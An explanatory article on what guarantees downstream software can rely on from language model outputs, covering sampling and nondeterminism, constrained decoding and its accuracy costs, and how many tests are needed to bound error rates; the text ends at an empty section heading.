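# Bounds on language model outputs that downstream systems can rely on

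## What is a bound on a language model's output?

A bound on a language model's output is a stated limit on what the output can be, or on how often it fails, together with the conditions under which the limit holds. Two examples are "the reply always parses as a date" and "at most 1% of answers are wrong, on questions of this kind". A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, a document or instructions, it produces a reply. Companies now build these models into other software, where the reply often goes to another program before any person sees it. The program, model or organisation that uses the reply is the downstream system. It may store the reply in a database, pay a bill based on it, or run it as code.

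### How a model produces text

Models work on tokens: words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the caller can often choose. A low temperature piles probability onto the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The software that runs the model draws one token at random with these probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and begins again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. At temperature zero the formula breaks down (it would divide by zero), and the software takes the most probable token every time. Engineers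 call this greedy decoding.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the probabilities at one such step. The token "know" had 49.75%, "have" had 43.91%, "need" had 3.18%, and all other tokens shared the remaining 3.16%. Sampling would pick "know" about half the time, while greedy decoding would always pick it.

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

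$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the reply. Suppose a model writes an amount as the tokens "1240", ".", "50" and the end marker, with probabilities 0.99, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.98. The probability of the whole string is their product, about 0.92. A reply of a thousand tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about one in 23,000, so almost any particular page of text is improbable, however good it is.

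The probability of "1240.50" is the chance that the model will write that string after this prompt, not the chance that 1240.50 is the correct amount. A model can assign a probability of 0.99 to a misread digit, or split its probability between "1240.50" and "1,240.50" when both are right. Softmax probabilities are also never zero, because an exponential is never zero. Plain sampling therefore gives every possible string, even an apology instead of a number, some chance of appearing unless something outside the model blocks tokens.

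### Specifications and contracts

In ordinary software, developers write down what each unit of code must do and use testing and verification to check that it does it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how callers then rely on that specification "without checking it again". They can do so because the code fixes the unit's behaviour.

A common form of specification is the contract, which consists of a precondition that the caller must ensure and a postcondition that the component then guarantees. Computer scientists write this as $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$, which means that if $P$ is true before command $C$ runs, $Q$ is true afterwards. For example, a square-root function may require a non-negative number and guarantee a result whose square is that number, up to rounding. If a program passes in −4, the guarantee does not apply. Weng and colleagues point out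 that when $C$ is a call to a language model, $Q$ holds only where the surrounding program checks it.

Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Specifications* that language models are hard to build with because they lack specifications. They attribute the growth of older engineering fields to five properties: engineers can verify a component, debug it, combine it with others, reuse it, and let it make decisions without supervision. They argue that all five depend on knowing what each component should do. Their example is a database engine's optimiser, a module that rearranges queries to run faster. Its specification requires a query's result to stay the same, so a team can work on the optimiser or replace it without studying the rest of the engine. Someone who replaces one language model with another in an application has no comparable assurance.

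The paper separates two kinds of specification. A statement specification describes what the task is, and a solution specification describes how to tell whether an answer is right. "Solve $x^3 - x = 0$" supplies both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. "What is the longest river in the world?" is a clear question, but a person who has to ask it has no way to reject "the Mississippi". "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" is unclear because there is a Venice in California and a Paris in Texas. According to the paper, most prompts have at least one inadequate specification because they are so easy to write in everyday language.

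This is persuasive about prompts, but ambiguity is only part of the problem. An instruction to copy the amount payable from an invoice can be perfectly precise, and a model may still read an 8 as a 3. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that an unambiguous prompt is of little use if the model cannot follow it. They also acknowledge that weak specifications, such as tests that leave many paths through the code untried, are enough for most ordinary software. A text editor can crash occasionally because its user can restart it, but a payment system acting on its own has nobody to restart it.

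They also observe that a specification can be exact about something random. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, customers arrive at an average rate $\lambda$ and a server handles them at an average rate $\mu$. Nobody can predict when the next customer will arrive, but the mean time a customer spends in the system is exactly $1/(\mu - \lambda)$, and an observer can use statistics to check a real queue against that figure. A language model's specification could have the same form. For example, Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, puts a contract around every model call and explicitly treats whether the contract is satisfied as a matter of probability.

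### The parts of a usable bound

A company might use a model to read the totals on its suppliers' invoices and send them to a payment system. A suitable bound for that system might be that, on invoices from the company's current suppliers, at most 1% of the extracted totals differ from the amount payable printed on the invoice. The company has 95% confidence in this bound, provided that the model, prompt and scanner are unchanged from the test.

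The property here is agreement with the printed amount payable, and it must be defined in enough detail to settle disputes, such as whether the right figure in the wrong currency counts as an error. The limit on the error rate is 1%. The population is the set of inputs the limit covers, here invoices from current suppliers but not new ones. The 95% describes the evidence for the limit and is easily confused with the 1%. The limit is inferred from a finite sample of invoices, which may by luck contain unusually few errors. A method with 95% confidence sets the limit too low for at most one sample in twenty. The bound also depends on assumptions, which tend to stop holding without anyone noticing. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented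 evidence. When the conditions change, the evidence no longer applies, so anything affected by a new prompt, model, tool or workflow has to be tested again.

Bounds on the same invoice reader can differ enormously in strength. Four of them are worth keeping apart:

| Bound | Where it must hold | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| The output is a number | Every reply | The supplier's phone number in place of the total |
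| At most 1% of totals are wrong on average | All invoices taken together | Every invoice from one small supplier read wrongly |
| At most 1% of totals are wrong for every supplier | Each supplier's invoices taken separately | Errors that fall on each supplier's largest invoices |
| This total is right | The one invoice in hand | No error in this total |

A program can confirm that an output is a number from the output alone, without an invoice, a sample or a confidence level. This bound is therefore the easiest of the four to check, but it is also the least informative.

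A bound on the average error rate can hold even when the error rate for one supplier is far higher. Say the company receives 10,000 invoices, 9,900 from one large supplier and 100 from a small one. If the model reads all of the large supplier's invoices correctly and none of the small one's, the average error rate is exactly 1%. A 1% bound on the average holds, yet the small supplier never receives the right payment. A guarantee that no supplier's error rate exceeds 1% also keeps the average within 1%, but it is harder to establish because it requires evidence about each supplier, including those that send three invoices a year.

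An error rate, however low, doesn't show that a particular total is right. Knowing that 99 totals in 100 are correct doesn't identify the wrong one. To vouch for a single total, someone needs evidence about that invoice, such as line items and tax that add up to the same figure. Which bound a downstream system needs depends on what it does next. A company may be able to budget for 100 wrong payments in 10,000 and recover the money later, although those errors could still involve any amount of money. Before it transfers two million euros, it will want a bound that applies to that specific payment.

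### Why the same prompt can give different replies

A language model's outputs are variable if they differ for the same input, and unreliable if they fail the specification. People often confuse the two when they blame the unpredictability of language models on randomness. Sampling is the obvious source of variability, and setting the temperature to zero should remove it, but in practice outputs can still vary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in its programming documentation that even at temperature 0.0 results "will not be fully deterministic".

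Horace He measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

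The cause begins with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition matters. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A model's forward computation adds up long lists of numbers, and a different order shifts the final probabilities slightly. The shift usually has no visible effect, but it can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, a second run on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead of "know", and the rest of the output followed from that word.

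The order of additions changes mainly because a server saves time by processing requests from several users together in a batch. The number of requests in the batch affects how the processor splits up its sums, so one user's reply depends on how busy the server is. Yuan and colleagues attributed the changes to parallel threads, whose scheduling varies. Horace He showed that this cannot be the main cause, since multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one graphics processor gives identical results down to the last bit. He rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new routines and 26 with the standard software.

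So repeatability is available, with drawbacks and within limits. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for a widely used open-source server, built on He's work. Getting identical results across different types of processor is harder, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) restricts the arithmetic further to do it. Customers of a hosted model have less control. Cohere, which sells access to its own models, documents a "seed" setting that makes consecutive requests return the same tokens, but adds that model updates may invalidate it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may put a new version behind an old name without announcing it. Some recent models also don't let the caller set the temperature to zero. According to LiteLLM, whose software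 passes requests to many providers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature other than the default.

The effect of run-to-run variation depends on the task. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A model's reading of a clearly printed total should therefore be stable, but its answer may change between runs if an invoice has two plausible totals. Long chains of reasoning have many more points where two tokens can be nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on competition mathematics under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always with greedy decoding. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points at the usual 16-bit precision and zero at 32-bit. The assumptions behind a bound can therefore include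 the hardware and the numerical precision.

### Why a repeatable model can still be wrong

Where He's replies first diverged, both continuations were true, since Queens is part of New York City, so outputs can vary without any of them being wrong. Consistent errors are more dangerous. For example, a model that always takes the subtotal before tax will return the same wrong number every time it processes a given invoice.

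In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency separately from success. They ran 15 models five times on each task and scored the consistency of outcomes as $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. A model that succeeds on every run or fails on every run scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time would score 0. Consistency was low for all the models, and the smaller ones were often at least as consistent as the larger ones.

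Agreement between different models does not prove correctness either. For *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, the security firm Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a one-line function from C into Python. The function adds 1 to an integer. All three gave the same translation, and none mentioned that C leaves the result undefined when the number grows too large for its storage, whereas Python returns the larger number. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning. But C allows Python's behaviour here, so whether the translation is wrong depends on what the surrounding program relied on, which was not in the prompt.

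In *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development* (2025), the software engineer Martin Fowler compares language models to the materials other engineers work with. Structural engineers build in tolerances for what they cannot measure, and process engineers expect workers to make occasional mistakes. Software engineers have been the exception because their machines were deterministic, but language models may change that. Fowler advises asking a model for any numerical answer at least three times to see how much the answers vary.

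The undated essay *Nondeterminism's not the problem* argues that a fully deterministic model would be just as untrustworthy as a nondeterministic one, because prompts, unlike source code, have no defined meaning. The Java language has an 892-page specification of what its code means, and if a program behaves otherwise, somebody has a bug to fix. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, would be exactly as useful if it picked at random which part of the processor holds each value. It would produce a different file on nearly every run, but each file would do what the source code specifies.

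The essay is right about determinism, and its point sets a condition on Fowler's comparison. Asking the model three times can reveal an answer that varies, but not a mistake it repeats each time, such as giving the subtotal. A tolerance also requires a defined quantity. An engineer quoted in *Building Castles in the Air, but With Surprise Physics* gives the example of a metal sheet 1 mm thick, plus or minus 0.05 mm, which specifies both what to measure and how far off it can be. A misplaced decimal point can make an invoice total wrong by a factor of 100, so the process engineer's error rate is a closer parallel than a tolerance. An error rate needs only a definition of what counts as an error. That definition can refer to the output, as "the amount payable printed on the invoice" does, without giving the prompt a formal meaning. The same article points out that, unlike with sheet metal,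 developers still have to discover the uncertainty afresh for each application and each model.

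## Can the format of an output be guaranteed?

Software can guarantee any format that it can check as the model generates the text, provided that the model finishes its reply. The guarantee has to come from software around the model because plain sampling can produce any string. This software usually uses constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format. The guarantee covers only form, so a well-formed reply can still contain errors, such as a wrong amount. In some experiments, enforcing the format made wrong answers more common.

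### How constrained decoding works

Programs often exchange data as JSON, a text format that puts named fields in braces, as in `{"total": 1240.50, "currency": "EUR"}`. A developer lists the permitted fields and their types in a JSON schema. The software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid.

While the model writes, a parser tracks where the partial output stands in the grammar. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) illustrates this with an object that has a single numeric field, "value". An opening brace is valid at the start, but not after `{"val`, where only the rest of the field's name can follow. The software therefore works out the allowed tokens afresh at every step. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which engineers call masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

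$$q(t \mid s) = \frac{p(t \mid s)}{\sum_{u \in A(s)} p(u \mid s)} \quad \text{for } t \in A(s)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt and the text so far, $p$ is the model's own probability, and $A(s)$ is the set of allowed tokens. Suppose that after `{"total": ` a model gives 0.50 to "1240", 0.10 to "124" and 0.40 to a quotation mark, which would begin a piece of text. The schema requires a number, so the software blocks the quotation mark, and the probabilities of "1240" and "124" rise to 0.83 and 0.17.

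A partial text is extendable if at least one string in the grammar begins with it. The empty text is extendable as long as the grammar contains any string. The parser allows a token only if the text stays extendable, and it allows the end marker only when the text is already a complete string in the grammar. Any output that reaches the end marker therefore satisfies the grammar.

The argument doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so it holds for any model and any prompt. It assumes that the parser is correct, and it doesn't prove that the reply will end. For instance, JSON permits any amount of white space between elements, and OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, warns that a model in the older "JSON mode" may produce white space until it reaches the token limit if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON.

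OpenAI introduced JSON mode in 2023, which ensured valid JSON but not conformity to a particular schema. In August 2024 the company added constrained decoding against a developer's own schema. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, the new model gpt-4o-2024-08-06 scored 100% with this feature on, while the older gpt-4-0613 scored under 40%. Most of that gap comes from the difference between the models, since OpenAI reports that training alone had brought the new model to 93%. Constrained decoding supplied the last seven points, without which a program that needs the schema would fail on 70 of every 1,000 replies.

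### What providers promise now

Schema enforcement has since become a standard product. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) promises responses that "guarantee adherence to a specific schema". Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced a public beta in November 2025, and general availability followed in February 2026. The guarantee also covers tool calls, in which a model outputs the name and arguments of a function for the surrounding program to run. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes applying the same token blocking to those arguments. People who run open models themselves can enforce schemas with free tools such as Outlines and XGrammar.

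The current documentation lists exceptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises compliance only "in most cases", and the cases it excludes differ in how easily a program can notice them:

| Situation | What the caller receives | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses the request | A refusal, which need not match the schema | A refusal field (OpenAI) or stop reason (Anthropic) |
| The reply reaches the token limit | JSON that breaks off | A stop reason or status |
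| A content filter interrupts the reply (OpenAI) | JSON that may break off | A stop reason or status |
| The schema uses an unsupported feature | No output | An error |
| A fixed text value comes back with different capitals (Anthropic) | "Conversation Topic 3" for "Conversation topic 3" | None |

A caller can handle the first four by checking the status before reading the text. The last is harder to catch because the response completes normally. A program that looks for an exact match won't find the returned category if its capitalization differs, so Anthropic advises ignoring case when comparing such values.

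Unsupported schema features limit what a developer can ask for. OpenAI enforces numeric ranges and text patterns, except on models that a customer has fine-tuned. Anthropic enforces neither numeric ranges nor text lengths, and it rejects recursive schemas, which allow an element to contain others of its own kind to any depth. Most of its client libraries work around this. If a field has a minimum of 100, the library removes the rule from the schema, writes it into the field's description for the model to read, and in some languages checks the reply afterwards. The model can therefore still return 99, though the check will catch it where there is one.

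Providers also limit the size of schemas. Anthropic accepts at most 24 optional fields across the schemas in one request, because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar, and it stops compiling a schema after 180 seconds. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields and ten levels of nesting.

### How masking distorts the probabilities

Masking also changes the relative probabilities of the valid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that writes five binary digits. Each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. If the model wrote freely and the invalid strings were thrown away, each valid string would have probability 1/17.

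Masking allows either digit as the first token, since each begins at least one valid string, and the model writes 0 half the time. After a 0, the software allows only zeros. The string 00000 therefore appears with probability 1/2 and each of the other 16 valid strings with probability 1/32, although the model without masking assigns all 17 the same probability.

The mask tests whether a token *can* lead to a valid output and ignores how likely the model is to reach one. After a first 1, every continuation is valid. After a first 0, the model left to itself would produce a valid string only once in 16 tries. An undistorted decoder would multiply the two probabilities:

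$$p(t \mid s, \text{valid}) \propto p(t \mid s) \cdot P(\text{valid} \mid s, t)$$

For the first digit, this gives 1/2 × 1/16 for 0 and 1/2 × 1 for 1. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 1/17 and 16/17, the correct probabilities.

The same thing happens in real code. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to complete a call that computes the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0. The model assigned 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in that version, 19.21% to the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, a valid name for a different operation. A mask that blocks nonexistent names still has to allow "matrix" as a first token, because `matrix_power` begins with it. Once the model had written "matrix_", the mask blocked "rank", and the probability of `matrix_power` rose to 57.70%. The program then calls a real function that does the wrong thing, which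 is worse for the developer than an error message about a missing function.

Several corrections exist, and they trade speed against accuracy. The simplest is to generate whole outputs without constraints until one is valid. This reproduces the right distribution exactly and takes about two tries in the five-digit example. With a strict schema and a weak model, it could take thousands, and a program that limits the number of tries may get no valid output. A method called ASAp samples repeatedly and adjusts the token probabilities after each attempt as it learns which beginnings can't lead to a valid output. Li and colleagues' decoder instead revises earlier tokens. When "rank" is blocked, it recalculates the probability of the earlier token "matrix", which drops from 60.46% to 0.55%, and usually replaces that token. On function names from real code on GitHub, this improved accuracy by up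 to 38.93% relative to ordinary masking.

Özgü and colleagues estimate the missing factor, $P(\text{valid} \mid s, t)$, in advance. For each grammar, they let the model write 1,000 outputs without constraints and record which are valid. They use these outputs to train a very small model that predicts validity from the parser's current state and the candidate token. During generation, the software multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction. They measured the remaining distortion as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Averaged across grammars, it was four to five times lower than under masking. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, while ASAp was up to 20 times slower.

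These corrections keep the format guarantee, because they only choose among valid outputs. They only restore the model's own probabilities, so if a model assigns a higher probability to a misread 3 than to the printed 8, a corrected decoder will too.

### Valid outputs with wrong contents

Constraints affect format errors and content errors very differently. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) gave 14 tasks to five open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Without constraints, 78.6% to 100% of outputs matched the schema, depending on the model. With constraints applied by either Outlines or XGrammar, all outputs from all five models matched.

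Enforcing the format also eliminated some wrong answers. On a receipt task, two models had read the prices correctly but written them as text instead of numbers, and their accuracy rose from zero to 100% once the software forced a number. Another task required two tool calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, with or without constraints, and the schema permitted this because it required at least one call. A different small model made both calls under XGrammar, with an email body that read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", and received full marks.

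Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares a model's tool calls with the expected function and arguments. For Qwen3-8B, enforcing the schema raised the share of validly formatted calls by 15.5 points, to 100%, and the share of correct calls by 5.5 points, to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcement left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%. Even with every call validly formatted, each model got more than four in ten wrong. Qwen's gain probably came from calls that had the right content but could not be parsed, although Verma did not publish the item-by-item changes needed to check this.

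### When a constraint lowers accuracy

Constraining a model's output can also make its answers less accurate. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on simple puzzles, with 15,000 generations in all. Enforcing a schema with a single answer field, instead of only asking for JSON, raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

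The loss in accuracy was smaller for a downstream system, because many of the earlier correct answers were in JSON that no program could use. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. The share of valid but wrong outputs changed much more, rising from 49.5% to 88.9%. A parser would previously have rejected more than a third of the replies and could have requested another try, but afterwards it had no invalid replies to reject.

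Ray's calendar experiment removes that complication. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to turn 200 requests into calls that schedule a meeting. Its output was always valid in both conditions, but 91.5% of the calls were correct when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when the software enforced the schema. Nearly all the errors were in the duration. When one request asked for a 30-minute meeting, the model scheduled 180 minutes, which the schema accepted because it required only a whole number of at least 1. Enforcement doesn't always reduce accuracy, however. SmolLM2, one of the three puzzle models, gave more right answers under enforcement because it handled JSON so badly without it.

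Two groups separated the cost of asking for a format from the cost of enforcing it. Verma used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, used the harder MATH500. The figures are percentages of right answers:

| Model and test | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (Verma) | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
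| gpt-oss-20b, GSM8K (Verma) | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K (Verma) | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 (Reddy and colleagues) | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MATH500 (Reddy and colleagues) | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 |

Across all six models that Reddy and colleagues tested, requesting the format lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 9 to 28. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, cites work by Lee and others that found the reverse, with the request lowering scores by 3.9 points on average and enforcement by only 1.6 more. Results can differ widely even for the same model on the same test. Under enforcement, Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.9% on GSM8K in the main experiment by Reddy and colleagues, but 55.2% in Verma's. The loss evidently depends on the prompt, the schema and the software as much as on the model, so a developer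 has to measure it on the combination they plan to use. These models are also small by current standards, and the large hosted ones may lose much less.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss to low feasible mass, their term for the total probability that the model gives to allowed tokens before masking. If a model is about to write "The answer is" and the software forces an opening brace instead, the feasible mass at that step is tiny. The model then continues from text it would hardly ever have written. In their example, the model has to solve $3(2x - 1) = 81$ using a schema with one field, for the answer. The constrained model wrote 27, but the solution is 14.

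Another, simpler reason may be that the schema left the model no room to write down the second step. Dividing 81 by 3 gives 27, so the model seems to have stopped after the first. Ray's data support this explanation. In a smaller study of four models, accuracy was 26.8% with only an answer field and 36.5% when the schema also had a field for the reasoning.

A grammar can also be too narrow. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tests a decoder that blocks type errors in TypeScript programs. The decoder also rejects some correct programs because it doesn't support features such as user-defined types. At the lowest temperature tested, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without constraints and 72.3% with them. The constraints led models away from the programs they would normally write and into rambling ones that ran out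 of time or tokens. In a separate experiment on syntax, a grammar that accepted every valid program improved correctness by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Incomplete grammars reduced correctness by up to 97%.

An invoice schema can also be too narrow. If the total must be a number and the document is a delivery note with no total, the model still has to produce a number. OpenAI warns that the model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling it what to return in that case. The schema can also allow an empty value.

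Allowing a model to answer "None" doesn't ensure that it will do so when it should. Lee gave three small Qwen models a choice of ten tools plus "None", and included 200 requests for which no tool was suitable. The models were tested in English and Korean. Compared with free text, constraining the output reduced correct refusals in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and did not clearly increase them in any. The constraint consistently helped on requests that needed a tool, so a developer who looked only at those would have concluded that it was an improvement.

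### Writing a draft before the structured output

If the trouble comes from solving a problem and formatting the answer at the same time, one remedy is to do them in sequence. Reddy and colleagues have the model write an unconstrained draft, then add that draft to the prompt for a second pass in which the software enforces the schema. With the draft in the prompt, the braces and field names are no longer improbable, and the model mostly has to copy an answer. Compared with ordinary constrained decoding, this method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 86.4% to 95.2% for one with 14 billion. Accuracy improved for every model on all four of their tests, though sometimes by only a percentage point or two.

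The second pass adds time and cost, and can introduce copying errors. If the draft is already valid JSON, ordinary code can repackage it without a model. Ray did this in the calendar experiment and kept the full 91.5%. Neither method can correct a wrong draft, so [a separate check on the content](#) is still needed.

A single pass can achieve part of the same effect if the schema has a reasoning field before the answer field, as OpenAI suggested in 2024. The order matters because the answer can't benefit from reasoning written after it. Anthropic puts required fields ahead of optional ones, whatever order the developer chose, so an optional reasoning field would come after a required answer. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

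## How low an error rate can testing establish?

If a model passes $n$ independent tests without an error, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about $3/n$. So 300 error-free tests are enough to establish the 1% limit for the invoice reader. Establishing a limit of one in a billion, which some aircraft equipment has to meet, would take three billion. The same arithmetic applies to any program, but sound tests are harder to get for a language model.

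### The 3/n rule

Suppose a model gets a fraction $p$ of its inputs wrong, and a tester draws inputs at random from those the model will meet in use. The model passes one test with probability $1-p$ and all $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. With an error rate of 5%, it would get through 300 tests about twice in ten million attempts, so 300 clean results make 5% very hard to believe. The 95% bound is the error rate at which a clean run still has a 5% chance:

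$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 minutes |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 95 years |

Raising the confidence level requires comparatively few extra tests. Going from 95% to 99% replaces the 3 with 4.6, so the 1% limit takes about 460 tests instead of 300.

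Each observed error raises the bound. With one error in $n$ tests, the bound is the error rate $p$ at which the chance of seeing one error or none is 5%, which the tester finds by solving $(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$. This bound is about $4.7/n$, and with two errors it rises to about $6.3/n$. For 300 tests, the bounds are 1.57% with one error and 2.08% with two. To support a limit of 1%, a tester needs 299 tests with no errors, 473 with one or 628 with two.

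The tester has to choose the number of tests beforehand. Someone who plans 299 tests, sees one error and then continues to 473 gives the model a second chance to pass. A model with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass this procedure about 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

Good models can also fail short test runs. A model that errs on 0.5% of inputs, half the permitted rate, passes 299 tests without an error only 22% of the time. With 3,000 tests, the tester can allow up to 20 errors and still support the claim that the error rate is below 1%, and the same model passes about 92% of the time. A company that wants to support that claim should therefore plan for well over 300 tests.

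### Why testing falls short for life-critical software

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what such tests would involve for systems like aircraft controls. Both worked at NASA. The usual requirement was a failure probability between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ for a mission of one to ten hours. Software doesn't wear out, so a fault is there from the start, but its failures look random because the outside world supplies the inputs. If the program handles $K$ inputs an hour for $t$ hours and fails on each with probability $p$, the probability that the mission fails is

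$$P = 1 - (1-p)^{Kt}$$

A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them in ten hours. To keep $P$ at $10^{-9}$, it can fail on at most about three inputs in $10^{15}$.

A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see the first failure. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement, they would have to run the copies for three times as long without a failure. Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

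Developers normally repair a program when it fails. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the program's failure rates over its whole history of repairs and extrapolates. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required rate, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to find. They also considered voting among separately written versions of a program, but the calculation is valid only if the versions [fail independently](#), which feasible tests can't establish.

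Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs much less often than tests can be run. If a system receives an input only once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. Many uses of language models fit this exception. But those 16 days contain almost 14 million tests, and somebody has to know the right answer to each. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

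### Other kinds of evidence

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes a similar argument about a wider range of evidence: testing, growth models, calculations based on redundant parts, and a record of good engineering practice. Together these support stronger claims than any one of them alone, but they still fall short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. Society could then do without the system, deploy it with limited confidence, or set a lower requirement, at least at first, and openly treat that as a decision about acceptable risk.

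Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument about twenty years later and found that it still held. The lowest failure probability that anyone can credibly claim depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect. They had therefore set no fixed limit, though other authors had credited them with one, often $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but once a test is long enough, the main doubt is whether the software that runs it and the oracle that judges the results are correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of the British nuclear plant Sizewell B had needed a failure probability of $10^{-7}$ per demand, and a newer design needed $10^{-9}$.

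They also came to emphasize the difference between a bound and the confidence in it. Careful development and formal proof are meant to remove every fault. Doing them well makes it more likely that the program is perfect, but it doesn't show that an imperfect program would fail at most once in 100,000 demands.

Evidence of perfection is nevertheless useful in the right design. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a complex main channel paired with a very simple one, whose job is to bring the system to a safe state if the main channel fails. Let $P_A$ be the probability that the main channel fails dangerously on a demand, $P_B$ the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, and $C$ the probability of a cause that defeats both, such as a misread requirement. The probability of a dangerous failure is then at most

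$$C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B$$

With $P_A$ and $P_B$ at one in a thousand and $C$ at one in 100,000, this comes to 1.1 in 100,000. Testing can feasibly establish the main channel's figure, and proof and review supply the simple channel's. A language model could only be the main channel, because nobody can plausibly argue that it is perfect.

### What changes for language models

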